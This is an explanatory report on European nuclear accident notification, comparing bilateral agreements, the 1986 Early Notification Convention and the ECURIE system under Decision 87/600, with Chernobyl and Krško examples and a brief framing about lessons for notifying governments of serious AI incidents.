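# ECURIE and bilateral nuclear notification agreements, and what they suggest for AI incidents

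## Three layers of nuclear accident notification

Nuclear accident notification is the exchange of official warnings between states when radioactive material escapes, or looks likely to escape, from a reactor or another nuclear activity. In Europe, the duty to warn comes from three kinds of legal instrument. The first is bilateral agreements between neighbouring states, some of which date from the 1970s. The second is a worldwide treaty, the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (the Convention). The third is a 1987 European Community decision, implemented through a system called ECURIE (European Community Urgent Radiological Information Exchange). These layers overlap, so a serious accident at a French reactor near the German border could oblige France to warn Germany under all three.

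### Why neighbours need a warning, and why hours matter

Wind and water carry radioactive material across borders. The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on the night of 25 to 26 April 1986, and its burning core released radioactivity for ten days. According to *Clinical Experiences with Radiation Induced Thyroid Cancer after Chernobyl*, the wind carried it first to Belarus and western Russia and later to Scandinavia and parts of Western Europe. Belarus, then a Soviet republic, received 70% of the radioactivity.

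A government's options for protecting its people depend on when it learns of a radioactive release. The clearest case is radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland and can cause cancer there. A tablet of ordinary iodine protects the gland by filling it first. Carr, in *WHO recommendations on Iodine Thyroid Blocking*, gives a window of hours for taking the tablet, before the release or shortly after it. The Icelandic government advises on Island.is taking the tablets within the day before exposure or as soon as possible afterwards, and not starting more than eight hours after it.

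Poland's government ordered iodine for the population three days after the 1986 Chernobyl explosion, and within 24 hours of that order 75% of children in some areas had received it. *Managing Terrorism or Accidental Nuclear Errors, Preparing for Iodine-131 Emergencies*, a medical review, reports an estimate that this treatment cut the expected thyroid dose by nearly 40%. The iodine still helped because Poland was far from the reactor. The same three-day delay after an accident inside Poland would have made the tablets almost worthless. In Belarus, the authorities offered no iodine and did not stop children from drinking contaminated milk. Children under eight from the worst-hit places there received average thyroid doses of 0.6 to 3.1 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation), compared with 0.2 to 0.7 gray for adults.

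Iodine tablets, sheltering indoors, evacuation and food restrictions are all *protective measures*, steps that shield the public from radiation. All of them disrupt ordinary life, and a government that orders them needs to know what radioactive material has escaped, how much, and whether the release has stopped. In the first hours, the state where the accident happened usually knows the most about this.

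The Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours. On the morning of Monday 28 April, staff at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden found radioactivity they could not explain. The plant's managers raised the alert level and sent about 800 people to an assembly point ten kilometres away, as the Kyiv Post recounts in *The discovery*. The Swedes spent part of that first day suspecting that their own plant was leaking. Raised readings then came in from elsewhere in Sweden and from Finland, and weather analyses suggested a source to the east. A contemporary broadcast by RFE/RL, the American-funded radio service, reported readings in Norway at six times the normal level and described the northern countries' search for a source as futile. Moscow confirmed the accident that night, two days after the explosion and, as CBS News notes in *Almanac*, only after Sweden had announced its measurements.

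### Agreements between neighbours

By then, some European states had been promising for years to warn each other. *Bilateral, Regional and Multilateral Agreements Relating to Co-operation* (1990) collects the texts that governments sent to its publisher, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that promotes the peaceful and safe use of nuclear energy. The oldest European text in it on radiation emergencies is a 1963 agreement that Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden signed with the IAEA. It covers help after an accident (who directs the foreign teams, who pays for them and who bears the liability) but contains no general duty to warn.

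Nuclear warning arrangements began with *bilateral agreements*, made between pairs of neighbouring states, and what each pair promised varied a good deal. In 1977 West Germany reached understandings with Denmark and with the Netherlands under which each side would tell the other of plans to build nuclear facilities near their common border. Agreements about accidents soon followed. West Germany and Switzerland reached an understanding on protection in radiological accidents in 1978. France and Switzerland agreed to exchange information about such accidents in 1979, and France reached a similar understanding with West Germany in 1981. In 1985 Denmark and Sweden made an agreement about a single plant, Barsebäck, on the Swedish coast across the water from Copenhagen.

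In April 1984 the Soviet bloc's economic organisation, the Council for Mutual Economic Assistance (CMEA), issued its own criteria for informing neighbouring members of releases from nuclear power plants. A member was to warn its neighbour when a release reached levels that could endanger the neighbour's population. The members had not yet agreed on common levels, so the criteria offered provisional values, including 100 millisieverts of external radiation to the whole body. (The sievert measures radiation dose by its biological effect.) This was twenty times the annual limit of 5 millisieverts for members of the public in European Community law at the time. The criteria also forbade members to publish the information or use it for anything except preparing and carrying out protective measures.

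The bilateral layer is the oldest of the three, but it was patchy before Chernobyl, and much of it, like the other two layers, resulted from the accident. The earlier agreements were mostly between Western neighbours with reactors near a shared border, and the IAEA's index lists none between the Soviet Union and a Western neighbour from before the accident. Denmark and Finland concluded agreements with the Soviet Union in 1987, and Austria and Sweden did so in 1988. The Nordic states also made a round of agreements among themselves in 1986 and 1987, and Britain made agreements with Denmark and Norway in 1987 and with the Netherlands in 1988.

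### The Convention

Before 1986, the IAEA had offered its members guidelines on reporting accidents with effects across borders, but no worldwide treaty required such reports. The IAEA's Board of Governors called for a draft convention on 21 May 1986, less than four weeks after the Chernobyl explosion. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and adopted two texts by consensus, one on notification and one on assistance. A special session of the IAEA's General Conference adopted both on 26 September, exactly five months after the explosion.

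The treaty would enter into force thirty days after only three states had consented to it. Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway did so by signing on the day it opened for signature (Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty register, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*), and it took effect on 27 October 1986.

According to the IAEA's summary, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, the convention requires a state to report an accident whose release could matter for radiological safety in another state. The state must give the accident's time, place and nature, along with other data needed to assess the situation. It must notify the IAEA and, either directly or through the IAEA, the states that the accident may affect.

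Membership of the convention has grown slowly and is now wide. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, made up of 132 states and four international organisations (Euratom, the Food and Agriculture Organization, the World Health Organization and the World Meteorological Organization). Of the states, 31 have at least one operating nuclear power plant. Kyrgyzstan is the newest party, with effect from 17 October 2025.

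The drafting group sent the Board several competing proposals on which accidents the treaty should cover, and states still disagreed after the negotiations ended. When India ratified in 1988, it objected that the treaty imposed no duty to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. When Italy ratified in 1990, it called the first article unsatisfactory and said states should report every accident, including those with only domestic effects.

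Under Article 9 of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986), parties may consider bilateral or multilateral arrangements on the same subject. Article 10 preserves parties' rights and duties towards one another under existing agreements, and under future ones that fit the Convention's object and purpose. The drafters thus treated the worldwide treaty as a layer to which states could add others. However, the wording of Article 9, "may consider, where deemed appropriate", creates no duty to negotiate, even with a neighbour whose reactors are close by.

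### Euratom and Decision 87/600

The third layer belongs to the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom. According to *Nuclear Safety and Security in Europe*, it dates from 1957 and was one of three European Communities, another of which grew into today's European Union. Euratom remains a separate legal entity, though it shares the EU's member states and institutions. It runs no power stations. In a report under an international nuclear safety convention, Euratom states that each member state is responsible for the safety of installations on its territory, and that its own responsibilities centre on protecting workers and the public from radiation.

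That health mandate had created some duties to share information before 1987. Articles 35 and 36 of the Euratom Treaty require member states to continuously monitor radioactivity in air, water and soil and to send the results to the European Commission. These routine reports serve mainly to keep the Commission informed of the levels to which people are exposed, rather than to alert it to emergencies.

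Article 45(5) of the Council of the European Communities' *Directive 1980/836* (1980) required urgent notice to neighbouring member states and the Commission of "any accident involving exposure of the population", when the circumstances so required. The directive defined an accident fairly broadly, as an unforeseen event that damaged an installation or disrupted its normal operation and was likely to give even one person a dose above the legal limit. Like other directives, a type of Community law, it set a result and left each member state to reach it through its own legislation.

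A Community duty to warn neighbours of a nuclear accident therefore predates Chernobyl, and under the 1980 rule the overexposure of a single person could be enough to trigger it. But the article did not specify what a warning had to contain or which office should receive it, and the phrase "when the circumstances so require" let the state where the accident happened decide whether a warning was needed. Member states that did not border that state had no right to a direct warning. The rule was also of little use when a radioactive cloud came from outside the Community, as it did in 1986.

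The Council of the European Communities, made up of ministers from the member states' governments, filled much of this gap with its *Council Decision of 14 December 1987 on Community arrangements* (1987), hereafter Decision 87/600. In the preamble, it cited the older rules and added that Chernobyl had shown that the Commission needs all relevant information promptly and "in an agreed format" in an emergency. *The European Radiological Data Exchange Platform* (De Cort, 2018) traces ECURIE's legal origins along the same line, from the Treaty's monitoring articles through Article 45 of the directive and the Convention to Decision 87/600, which is still in force. ECURIE now uses a web platform open only to nominated national authorities and international organisations, according to the European Commission's *European Community Urgent Radiological Information Exchange (ECURIE)*.

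A Council Decision binds whoever the Council addresses it to, in this case all the member states, and unlike a treaty it needs no ratification. By 1987 all twelve member states had signed the Convention, as the preamble to Decision 87/600 notes, but signature alone bound few of them. According to Verdragenbank, Denmark was a full party from the start, while West Germany, Greece and the Netherlands had agreed to apply the treaty provisionally. France, which had the largest group of reactors in the Community, became a party only in 1989, followed by Italy in 1990, Portugal in 1993, Belgium in 1999 and Luxembourg in 2000. Decision 87/600 gave all twelve three months to comply, so Belgium, which also had reactors, came under the regional duty about eleven years before the worldwide one. Euratom itself acceded to the Convention only in November 2006, although the Decision's preamble had announced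 that the Community would take part.

Article 7 of the Decision preserves the member states' rights and duties under existing and future agreements in the field, in nearly the same words as Article 10 of the Convention. A state in an emergency therefore has to satisfy every layer that applies.

### Who sends a warning, and when

Both texts depend on offices that governments have named in advance. A *contact point* is the office that sends and receives a state's notifications. The Convention requires it to be available continuously, and Decision 87/600 likewise requires availability "on a 24 hour basis". A *competent authority* is the national body responsible for assessing the emergency and supplying information about it, such as a radiation protection agency. One office can fill both roles, but answering notifications at any hour is different work from interpreting the data.

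The *trigger* is the condition that obliges a state to notify. The Convention's trigger depends on whether a release may cross a border and matter for safety in another state, whereas that of Decision 87/600 depends on a government's decision to take widespread measures to protect its own public. It is not obvious which trigger covers more accidents or requires notification sooner, so the common description of ECURIE as the stricter system needs to be checked against the wording of both texts.

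What do Europe's regional and bilateral agreements add to a Convention that already has 132 member states? The answer also matters for artificial intelligence. Governments that wanted to warn one another of serious AI incidents would have to choose between demanding duties within a small group and light duties for nearly everyone, or combine the two. Nuclear notification offers about four decades of experience with universal, regional and bilateral agreements operating together.

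## Which events must be notified under the Convention and under ECURIE

The Convention requires notification of a release that may matter abroad, while Decision 87/600 requires it when a country decides to protect its own public. A very bad accident would probably meet both conditions within hours. A smaller accident, or one that mainly harms people in other countries, can meet one condition without the other.

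### The Convention's trigger

In the text that the Centre for International Law publishes, Article 1(1) creates a duty only if all of the following are true:

1. The accident involves a listed facility or activity that belongs to the state or to someone under its jurisdiction or control.
2. A release of radioactive material "occurs or is likely to occur".
3. The release has crossed an international border or may cross one.
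4. The release across the border "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

These conditions require different degrees of certainty. Berthold Moser, in a commentary reprinted in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), points out that a release which has not yet happened must be at least probable, but it need only be possible that the release will cross the border. The duty to notify can therefore arise before anything has escaped, as it might if a reactor near a border were losing its cooling but the building around it were still intact. Moser also reads "accident" broadly, so that several small instances of damage within a short time can together count as one, whether or not anyone could have foreseen them.

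The article sets no dose or quantity threshold for "radiological safety significance", so officials applying the phrase have to estimate what the material would do in another country.

The state that controls the source has the duty to notify. Moser interprets this as the state of registration for a privately owned ship or aircraft, and the launching state for a satellite. *Nuclear Safety After Chernobyl* (Cameron, 1988) mentions the nuclear-powered Soviet satellite that crashed in Canada in 1978. If the Convention had existed then, the Soviet Union would have had the duty to notify, even though the debris was in Canada.

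Article 1(2) lists the facilities and activities that count:

- nuclear reactors, "wherever located"
- nuclear fuel cycle facilities, such as plants that make or reprocess fuel
- facilities for managing radioactive waste
- the transport and storage of nuclear fuel and radioactive waste
- the manufacture, use, storage, disposal and transport of radioisotopes (radioactive forms of elements) for farming, industry, medicine and research
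- radioisotopes that power objects in space

The Convention requires notification only for accidents involving the sources on its long list. Under Article 3, states "may notify" accidents involving any other source, such as a nuclear weapon.

The border condition seems to come from an advisory text that predates the Convention. In the same volume, three lawyers from the IAEA's legal office (Rautenbach, Tonhauser and Wetherall) explain that international rules came late to nuclear safety because a power plant, unlike a ship or an aeroplane, stays inside one state's jurisdiction. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, governments discussed a binding agreement on nuclear accidents but settled for advisory texts first. One of these was the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). The experts who drafted the Convention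 worked from these guidelines, whose premise is that an accident becomes other states' business when something crosses the border.

### The trigger of Decision 87/600

The Council of the European Communities built its trigger from two parts, an event and a decision. The duty arises whenever a member state "decides to take measures of a wide-spread nature" to protect the general public in a radiological emergency that follows one of four events:

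- **(a)** an accident on its own territory at a listed facility or activity, with a significant release that has occurred or is likely
- **(b)** the detection, inside or outside its territory, of abnormal radioactivity that is likely to harm public health in that state
- **(c)** any other accident at a listed facility or activity with such a release, which will usually mean an accident abroad
- **(d)** any other accident with such a release, whatever the source

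The list of events is so broad that whether a state must give a warning will usually depend on whether its government has decided to take protective measures. If a government is evacuating a town because of radiation, for example, some item on the list almost certainly applies.

The Decision copies the Convention's list of facilities and activities almost word for word. (The Council wrote "any other nuclear fuel cycle facility" where the Convention has "any nuclear fuel cycle facility".) The list matters much less in the Decision. Under the Convention, a source missing from the list creates no duty, but points (b) and (d) of the Decision do not depend on the list. Point (b) does not require an accident either, so it would cover radioactive material that someone had spread deliberately, or a cloud whose origin was still unknown.

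The first notice also differs. Under the Convention, a state reports the accident's nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location, while under the Decision it reports the protective measures and its reasons for taking them.

The Council did not define "wide-spread". The term surely covers evacuating a town but not closing one hospital corridor. Lawyers could argue either way about advising gardeners in one district not to eat their lettuce. The European Commission now describes the duty as covering any radiological emergency for which member states decide to take measures to protect their population. This description omits "wide-spread", so a government that followed it would report somewhat more than the legal text requires.

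A trigger that depends on a decision delays notification, because deciding takes time. Article 2(2) reduces the delay by providing that a state "should whenever possible" tell the Commission, and the member states likely to be affected, that it intends to take such measures without delay. A neighbour could then hear of an evacuation before the order goes out and start preparing its own. But the Council wrote "should" here and "shall" in the paragraph before, so this is closer to a request than an obligation. It also doesn't help a neighbour when the state with the accident intends no measures.

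### Four invented events

In the following examples, every state is a Euratom member and a party to the Convention, except the state where the foreign cloud originates, which is outside Euratom.

| Event | Must a state notify under the Convention? | Must a state notify under Decision 87/600? |
|---|---|---|
| **Outbound release.** A reactor near a border releases radioactive iodine. The wind carries it straight into the neighbouring state, and the home government takes no measures. | Yes. The state with the reactor must notify. | Not the state with the reactor. The neighbour must, if it takes widespread measures. |
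| **Inland food ban.** A release far from any border contaminates farmland, and the government bans milk and vegetables from the region. | No. The state may notify voluntarily. | Yes, if the ban counts as widespread. |
| **Foreign cloud.** A state detects radioactivity from an accident abroad and restricts milk across the country. | Not the detecting state. The state of origin must, if it is a party. | Yes. The detecting state must notify. |
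| **Contained leak.** Radioactive water leaks inside a reactor building, and none is likely to get out. | No. | No. |

States wrote the Convention for cases like the outbound release, but the Decision does not require the home government to notify anyone in this case, because that government has taken no measures. Once the neighbour orders people indoors, it must notify the Commission and any other member states likely to be affected.

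The Convention closes this gap for states bound by both texts, but the gap was more serious in the early years. Until Belgium joined the Convention in 1999, neither text would have obliged its government to warn anyone of a release that blew abroad but did not lead to measures in Belgium. Its neighbours would have had to rely on the vaguer Community rule of 1980 or on their own agreements with Belgium.

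The inland food ban gives the opposite result. If no radioactive material is likely to cross a border, the Convention's third condition fails and only voluntary notification under Article 3 remains. Under the Decision, point (a) applies, so the state must notify even if its neighbours are in no danger. It must always notify the Commission directly, but it must notify other member states directly only if the emergency is likely to affect them. This broader duty fits Euratom's purpose. The Council based the Decision on Euratom's task of setting uniform health standards, and the preamble gives the even application of those standards throughout the Community as the reason for keeping all members informed. Countries that buy milk from the affected region also have some interest in knowing about a ban.

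When a state detects a radioactive cloud from abroad, the Convention does not require it to notify other states, because the accident did not involve a facility under its control. The Decision does, under point (b), or under point (c) once the source is known. This rule reflects the experience of 1986, which showed that a government can be the first in its region to know about an accident elsewhere.

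Detecting abnormal radioactivity does not by itself oblige a state to notify others under Article 2, however. Even if the Decision had existed in April 1986 and had bound Sweden, which was not then a member, the unexplained readings at the Forsmark plant would not have required Sweden to notify its neighbours until it imposed restrictions. Moving people to an assembly point was the plant's own precaution, not a government decision to protect the general public. Article 5 obliges the Commission to pass on whatever it learns about significant rises in radioactivity or about accidents outside the Community, even if no state has taken protective measures, but someone has to tell the Commission first.

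Neither text covers the contained leak, and that looks deliberate. The Convention would require notification if a release that might cross the border became likely. The Decision would require it if a significant release became likely and the government began a precautionary evacuation. Governments have other channels for events below these thresholds. The IAEA set up an Incident Reporting System in 1983, and its collection of agreements includes France's with West Germany (1981) and Luxembourg (1983), whose titles refer to "incidents or accidents". A law-review note, *Chernobyl: Its Implications for International Atomic Energy Regulation*, recommended amending the Convention to cover all nuclear incidents as well as accidents. That would have covered the contained leak, but it would also have produced many notices that no foreign government needed to act on. Real events at Fleurus in Belgium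 and Krško in Slovenia have since closely resembled the inland food ban and the contained leak, respectively.

### Is ECURIE stricter?

The outbound release falls under the Convention alone, so ECURIE is not stricter in the sense of covering everything the Convention covers and more. This gap matters because neighbours especially need a treaty when a government can ignore its own release because the wind is carrying it elsewhere.

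The claim is still partly right. The Decision drops the border condition, covers sources missing from the Convention's list, and binds states that are only downwind. Its range of notifiable events is wider than the Convention's in most respects, though narrower in an important one.

Either the Decision's trigger or the Convention's can be met first. If a reactor in the middle of a large country starts to fail, the government may evacuate the surrounding towns within two hours, while its forecasters still think that nothing will reach the border. In that case, the Decision's trigger is met first. If the same reactor is at the border and the wind is blowing outwards, the Convention's trigger is met first, perhaps long before the Decision's, which may never be met.

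A state bound by both must give notice as soon as it meets either condition, which benefits its neighbours. Practice also goes beyond both texts. Rautenbach and colleagues write in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA volume that a number of real events fell outside the strict scope of the Convention and its companion treaty on assistance, and that the IAEA's emergency centre helps manage the response to radiological events whatever their cause. The European Commission likewise lets authorities use the ECURIE platform to share urgent information on other events with potential radiological consequences. These practices are useful, but neither text requires a state to give notice of such events.

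### Who judges, and the incentive to wait

Under both the Convention and ECURIE, the government that has to send the warning makes the first judgement about whether an event requires one. Cameron thought the 1986 treaties showed that states were determined to keep national control over nuclear matters, and the Convention's first article fits that description well.

Norbert Pelzer, a scholar of nuclear law, criticizes the Convention's notification duty in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA volume. On his reading, the duty exists only if the state with the accident decides that there has been a release and that it matters for safety in other states. After Chernobyl, the Soviet Union asserted that no release had harmed other states. Pelzer argues that if the Convention had been in force, the Soviet Union would probably have stayed silent and been within its rights. The treaty therefore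 creates obligations "for the willing only", and those states would probably have given warning anyway.

This goes further than the wording. The test in Article 1 is whether a release "may" cross a border and "could" matter, with no phrase such as "in the opinion of the state concerned". A government that denied this with a reactor core burning in the open would have been wrong. Article 11 allows another party to dispute how a state has applied the treaty. If a year of consultation fails, either side can take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless one of them has opted out. But iodine tablets help only if taken within hours, so Pelzer is right about what happens on the day of an accident, even if a court might later disagree about the law.

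A government in this position has reasons to wait. Announcing an accident can frighten its own public and hurt its exports, and the next measurements might show that no announcement was necessary. A trigger based on harm, like the Convention's, makes it easy to delay because it depends on forecasts, and officials can always ask for another run of the weather model.

A trigger based on *measures*, like the Decision's, depends on something a government has done, which is much harder to deny. Nobody can keep the evacuation of a town secret for long. A government that wanted to avoid giving notice would have to leave its own people unprotected, which for most governments is far worse than embarrassment abroad. The Soviet case partly supports this. The authorities evacuated Pripyat, the town beside the Chernobyl plant, on 27 April 1986, the day before Moscow confirmed the accident. A rule like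 the Decision's would have required notice on the day of the evacuation. The rule is weaker when a government does too little at home. A restriction that no one imposes, such as the missing milk ban in Belarus, doesn't trigger a notice. Officials can also delay the formal decision, or keep the measures just small enough to call them local.

The Soviet bloc's 1984 criteria, which the IAEA reprints in Russian, limited discretion in another way. Their trigger was also based on harm, but they defined it with numerical doses. A state was to warn its neighbour when a dose might reach the whole-body level, or when a child's thyroid might receive 300 millisieverts from inhaled iodine. Officials were to calculate in advance, for each power plant, how large a release would produce such doses across the border, using the site's real dispersal conditions and ignoring any reduction from protective measures.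 A state therefore could not justify its silence by assuming that people across the border would stay indoors. In an accident, officials would compare the release with the figure already calculated for that plant.

A numerical threshold removes much of the guesswork during the worst hours of an accident, though someone still has to estimate the release honestly. It also shifts the argument to where the threshold should be set. The provisional levels were high, and where two neighbouring states had not agreed on their own level, the level of the state with the accident applied. If that state had calculated a release just below its level, it would have had a defensible reason not to notify.

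## How an ECURIE message is sent, forwarded and followed up

Under Decision 87/600, once a government has decided on widespread measures, it sends a warning, the Commission relays it, and every state that receives it has to report back. The Council of the European Communities set the timing of these steps with words such as "forthwith", "promptly" and "immediately" rather than deadlines in minutes or hours.

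### The path of a message

Under the first duty, set out in Article 2, the state must give notice of its measures and the reasons for them "forthwith", and must "promptly" add any information it has that could help other states limit the harm. Officials can therefore send a brief notice that they are evacuating a town before anyone knows how much has leaked.

The state's contact point sends the warning to the Commission and directly to the member states that the emergency is likely to affect, so they need not wait for the Commission to forward it. The Commission forwards it to the competent authorities of all the other members, so it also reaches any state the sender left out, perhaps one now at risk because the wind has changed.

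The Commission authenticates a notification before forwarding it, according to *International data and information exchange in Europe* (De Cort, de Vries and colleagues, 2011). The Decision does not mention this check, but it seems sensible, since a forged evacuation notice relayed to every EU government could do real harm. In 2011 the Commission's contact point was its security office in Brussels, and the competent authority was the radiation protection unit of its energy department, in Luxembourg.

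The timings of one real message are public. They appear in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Störfall im slowenischen Atomkraftwerk Krsko sowie im Atomkraftwerk Philippsburg* (2008), a written answer from the German government to members of parliament. Slovenia sent the message (on the wrong form, as it turned out) about a leak at its Krško plant on 4 June 2008. In local time, it travelled as follows:

- **17:38** Slovenia sends the alert to the Commission.
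- **18:08** The Commission distributes it to 30 states.
- **18:22** The situation centre of the German interior ministry, which is Germany's contact point, telephones the duty officer of the environment ministry, the competent authority.
- **18:26** The duty officer calls a member of the responsible unit.
- **18:56** Environment ministry staff reach their offices. More ECURIE messages are arriving.
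- **20:17** The ministry officially notifies the situation centres of the German states, by fax.
- **21:20** Slovenia's fifth and last message gives the all-clear.

The Commission took half an hour to pass on the message, and the German contact point took another quarter of an hour to reach the competent authority's duty officer. The official notice to the German states came almost two hours after that, although the head of the ministry's reactor safety department had told some state officials informally at about 19:20 because they happened to be meeting in Munich. The ministry might have moved faster if the first messages had described a large release, so these timings are a poor guide to a severe accident. They do show that a warning can take longer to pass between offices in one country than to cross Europe.

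The relay through Brussels was also quicker than the direct route that day. According to the German account, the Commission had already sent out its version when Slovenia used the IAEA's system to message Austria, Hungary, Croatia and Italy between 18:35 and 19:00.

### The nine items of information

Article 3 lists what the sender must supply. The receiving state can use each item for something different.

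| Item in Article 3 | What a receiving state can do with it |
|---|---|
| (a) Nature, time and exact location of the event, and the facility or activity involved | Work out how far away the source is and which radioactive materials to expect |
| (b) Cause of the accident, and how it may develop | Judge whether a larger release may follow, and whether to call in more staff |
| (c) Characteristics of the release: form, quantity, composition and effective height | Choose suitable measures (iodine tablets are useless without radioactive iodine) and start a dispersion model |
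| (d) Current and forecast weather and water conditions | Estimate where air or rivers will carry the material, and when it will arrive |
| (e) Results of environmental monitoring | Check the model against real readings |
| (f) Measurements of food, animal feed and drinking water | Decide which imports to test or hold back |
| (g) Protective measures taken or planned | Compare them with its own plans, and advise its citizens in the affected area |
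| (h) Measures to inform the public | Prepare for questions from people near the border who hear the other country's news |
| (i) Predicted behaviour of the release over time | Decide when to tell people to take tablets or stay indoors, and for how long |

A receiving state can use the size and height of the release (item c) and a weather forecast (item d) to run its own dispersion model, then compare the result with the sender's prediction (item i). The two may well differ, because weather services produce different forecasts and modellers make different assumptions. In 2011 De Cort and colleagues described a Commission system called ENSEMBLE that dealt with this by collecting the output of 24 models from Europe, the United States and Canada. A government could then see how many of the models predicted that the cloud would reach its territory, which is a better basis for deciding whether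 to close schools than any single forecast.

The Convention has a similar list, but it doesn't include food measurements or steps to inform the public. The Council may have added food measurements because the Community's members trade milk and vegetables freely.

The sender must supply the items only "as far as practicable and appropriate", and without endangering national security. The first qualification is hard to avoid, because nobody may know the composition of the release in the early hours of a reactor accident, and requiring a complete form would only delay the warning. However, it also allows a state to comply with a nearly empty message, at least at first. Article 3 then requires further information "at appropriate intervals", including on how the emergency is developing and when it ends. In the Krško case, Slovenia sent five messages in under four hours.

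### What receivers must report

Article 4 also places duties on the states that receive a warning. Each must promptly tell the Commission what measures it has taken and what recommendations it has issued in response. It must also report, at appropriate intervals, the radioactivity it measures in food, animal feed, drinking water and the environment. This duty does not depend on distance, so Portugal would have to report its readings after an accident in Finland.

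Article 4 also covers smaller steps than the trigger does, because it refers to measures and recommendations without the word "wide-spread". A government that advised gardeners in one district not to eat their lettuce might not have to send out a warning, but it would have to report the advice if it was responding to another government's warning. The Commission must forward all these reports to the other members.

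Measurements from the receiving states matter because the state with the accident may measure badly or report selectively. In 1986 the first useful data on Chernobyl came from Sweden and Finland. Under Article 4, every member's measurements serve as a check on the sender's account.

The Convention requires far less of receiving states than ECURIE does. It requires only the state with the accident and the IAEA to report, so a state that receives a notification does not have to share its own readings. The IAEA tells all parties that it has received a notification but sends the details only to those that ask, whereas the Commission must forward everything without being asked.

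The Convention, however, goes further on one point, because Article 6 requires the state with the accident to respond promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable, when an affected state asks for more information or for consultations. Decision 87/600 has no such clause, so a neighbour that wanted to know how high the plume had risen would have to rely on the Convention, a bilateral agreement or goodwill to get an answer.

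States outside Euratom join ECURIE under a 2003 agreement with the same nine items and matching duties for receivers. The National Assembly of Serbia's *Закон о потврђивању Споразума између Европске заједнице за атомску енергију (Еуратом)*, the law that ratified it for Serbia, reproduces the English text. Unlike the Decision, the agreement requires a participating country to inform only the Commission, which then informs everyone else. The country does not have to warn threatened neighbours directly, so a delay at the Commission would matter more.

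### Alert messages and information messages

ECURIE carries two kinds of message. An *alert message* gives formal notice of an emergency under the Decision. Belgium sent one at 23:31 on 28 August 2008, after its authorities had decided on protective actions because of a release of radioactive iodine (European Commission, *ECURIE ALERT*, 2008). An *information message* is voluntary and concerns a smaller event that other governments may want to know about, even if only to answer journalists' questions.

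The German government told the Bundestag that ECURIE and the IAEA's system both began as alarm systems, and that their operators later added ways to send information without raising an alarm. The IAEA created separate forms for this, and ECURIE's software was given a separate entry point.

Officials gave inconsistent accounts of ECURIE's use in 2008. DW's *Nuclear Alert* (2008) reports a Commission spokesman as saying that states used it frequently but that warnings were seldom serious enough to go to every member. A month later, the German government said that nobody had ever used it outside exercises. Perhaps the spokesman was counting voluntary messages and the government was counting only alerts. The spokesman's remark cannot describe formal notices, because Article 5 does not let the Commission decide that one is too minor to forward.

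The German answer also described the trigger incorrectly. The ministry told parliament that both systems apply only when a radioactive cloud is expected to cross a border, a condition that the Council left out of the Decision. The ministry made this mistake with weeks to prepare, so a duty officer choosing between two message types at night, perhaps for the first time, could easily make a similar one.

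### CoDecS, WebECURIE and IRIX

For years, the competent authorities wrote and sent their messages with CoDecS, a program developed by the Commission's research centre in Ispra, Italy. It looked much like an e-mail program and used the same transmission protocol, but it opened a direct connection between the two computers, and the sender got immediate confirmation of receipt. Ordinary e-mail passes through intermediate servers that store a message and send it on later, so the sender cannot be sure when it arrives. Each CoDecS message carried a digital signature, which let the recipient check who had sent it and whether it had been altered on the way. The Commission kept two CoDecS stations running at its contact point and two more at its competent authority, in case one failed.

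The form also used set fields, so officials elsewhere could read most of it without a translator. *The European Radiological Data Exchange Platform EURDEP* (De Cort, 2018) lists the categories: the nature of the event, conditions at the installation, the actual and potential release, the weather, protective actions and information for the public. Senders could add free text and attachments.

The Commission planned to replace CoDecS in 2012 with a website, WebECURIE, which is now the official tool. Duty officers can use the website from anywhere with an internet connection, whereas CoDecS ran on particular machines. In the design that De Cort and colleagues described before the launch, a "status board" would combine the information that CoDecS delivered as separate messages. Users would be able to view one country's report or a merged version of all reports, in full or as a one-page summary,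 and check which authority had last changed any field. This should help most in a large accident, when dozens of states are reporting measures and readings under Article 4 and officials don't have time to read every message.

The system also telephones national officials, who may be asleep or away from the website when an alert is posted. According to the European Commission's privacy statement for WebECURIE, an outside contractor, AlarmTILT, holds their phone numbers and calls them automatically in an emergency or an exercise. Users log in with more than one proof of identity, and the IAEA has access alongside the national authorities. In 2018 De Cort still listed fax as the backup, which can work when a website or its login service is down.

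An accident that could affect several countries usually requires reports to the IAEA as well as the Commission, so staff may have to enter the same facts twice during an emergency. The International Radiological Information Exchange (IRIX) standard, which the IAEA, the Commission and national experts developed together, can prevent this. It defines a report format in which each piece of data is labelled so that a computer can read it, and it specifies how one organisation's system submits a report to another's. If both systems accept IRIX, an authority can send the same report to the Commission and the IAEA without converting it.

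Adoption of IRIX was slower than the Commission had hoped. In 2011 it expected its own new website and the IAEA's to be compatible with IRIX. In 2020, Sangiorgi, Hernández-Ceballos and colleagues wrote in *The European Radiological Data Exchange Platform (EURDEP)* that ECURIE and the IAEA's notification system still used an older format that IRIX was meant to replace.

### How EURDEP carries the measurements

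An evacuation report can be typed by hand, but readings from thousands of detectors are too numerous for that. The Commission therefore runs EURDEP (European Radiological Data Exchange Platform), which collects measurements automatically from national monitoring networks. According to De Cort and colleagues, ECURIE member states that take part thereby fulfil their duty under Article 4 to send environmental readings. Food coverage was still incomplete in 2018, when De Cort named milk among the samples that the platform should gradually add.

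EURDEP began with six countries, which e-mailed readings from about 300 stations once a week. By 2011 it had about 4,400 stations measuring gamma dose rate, which is how much penetrating radiation reaches a spot each hour. De Cort put the number at 5,100 in 2018, and the European Commission's *Radiological Maps* listed about 5,500 in August 2026, roughly the same as in 2020. A network that submits its readings gets full access to everyone else's, which gives countries outside Euratom a reason to take part even though they have no legal duty to.

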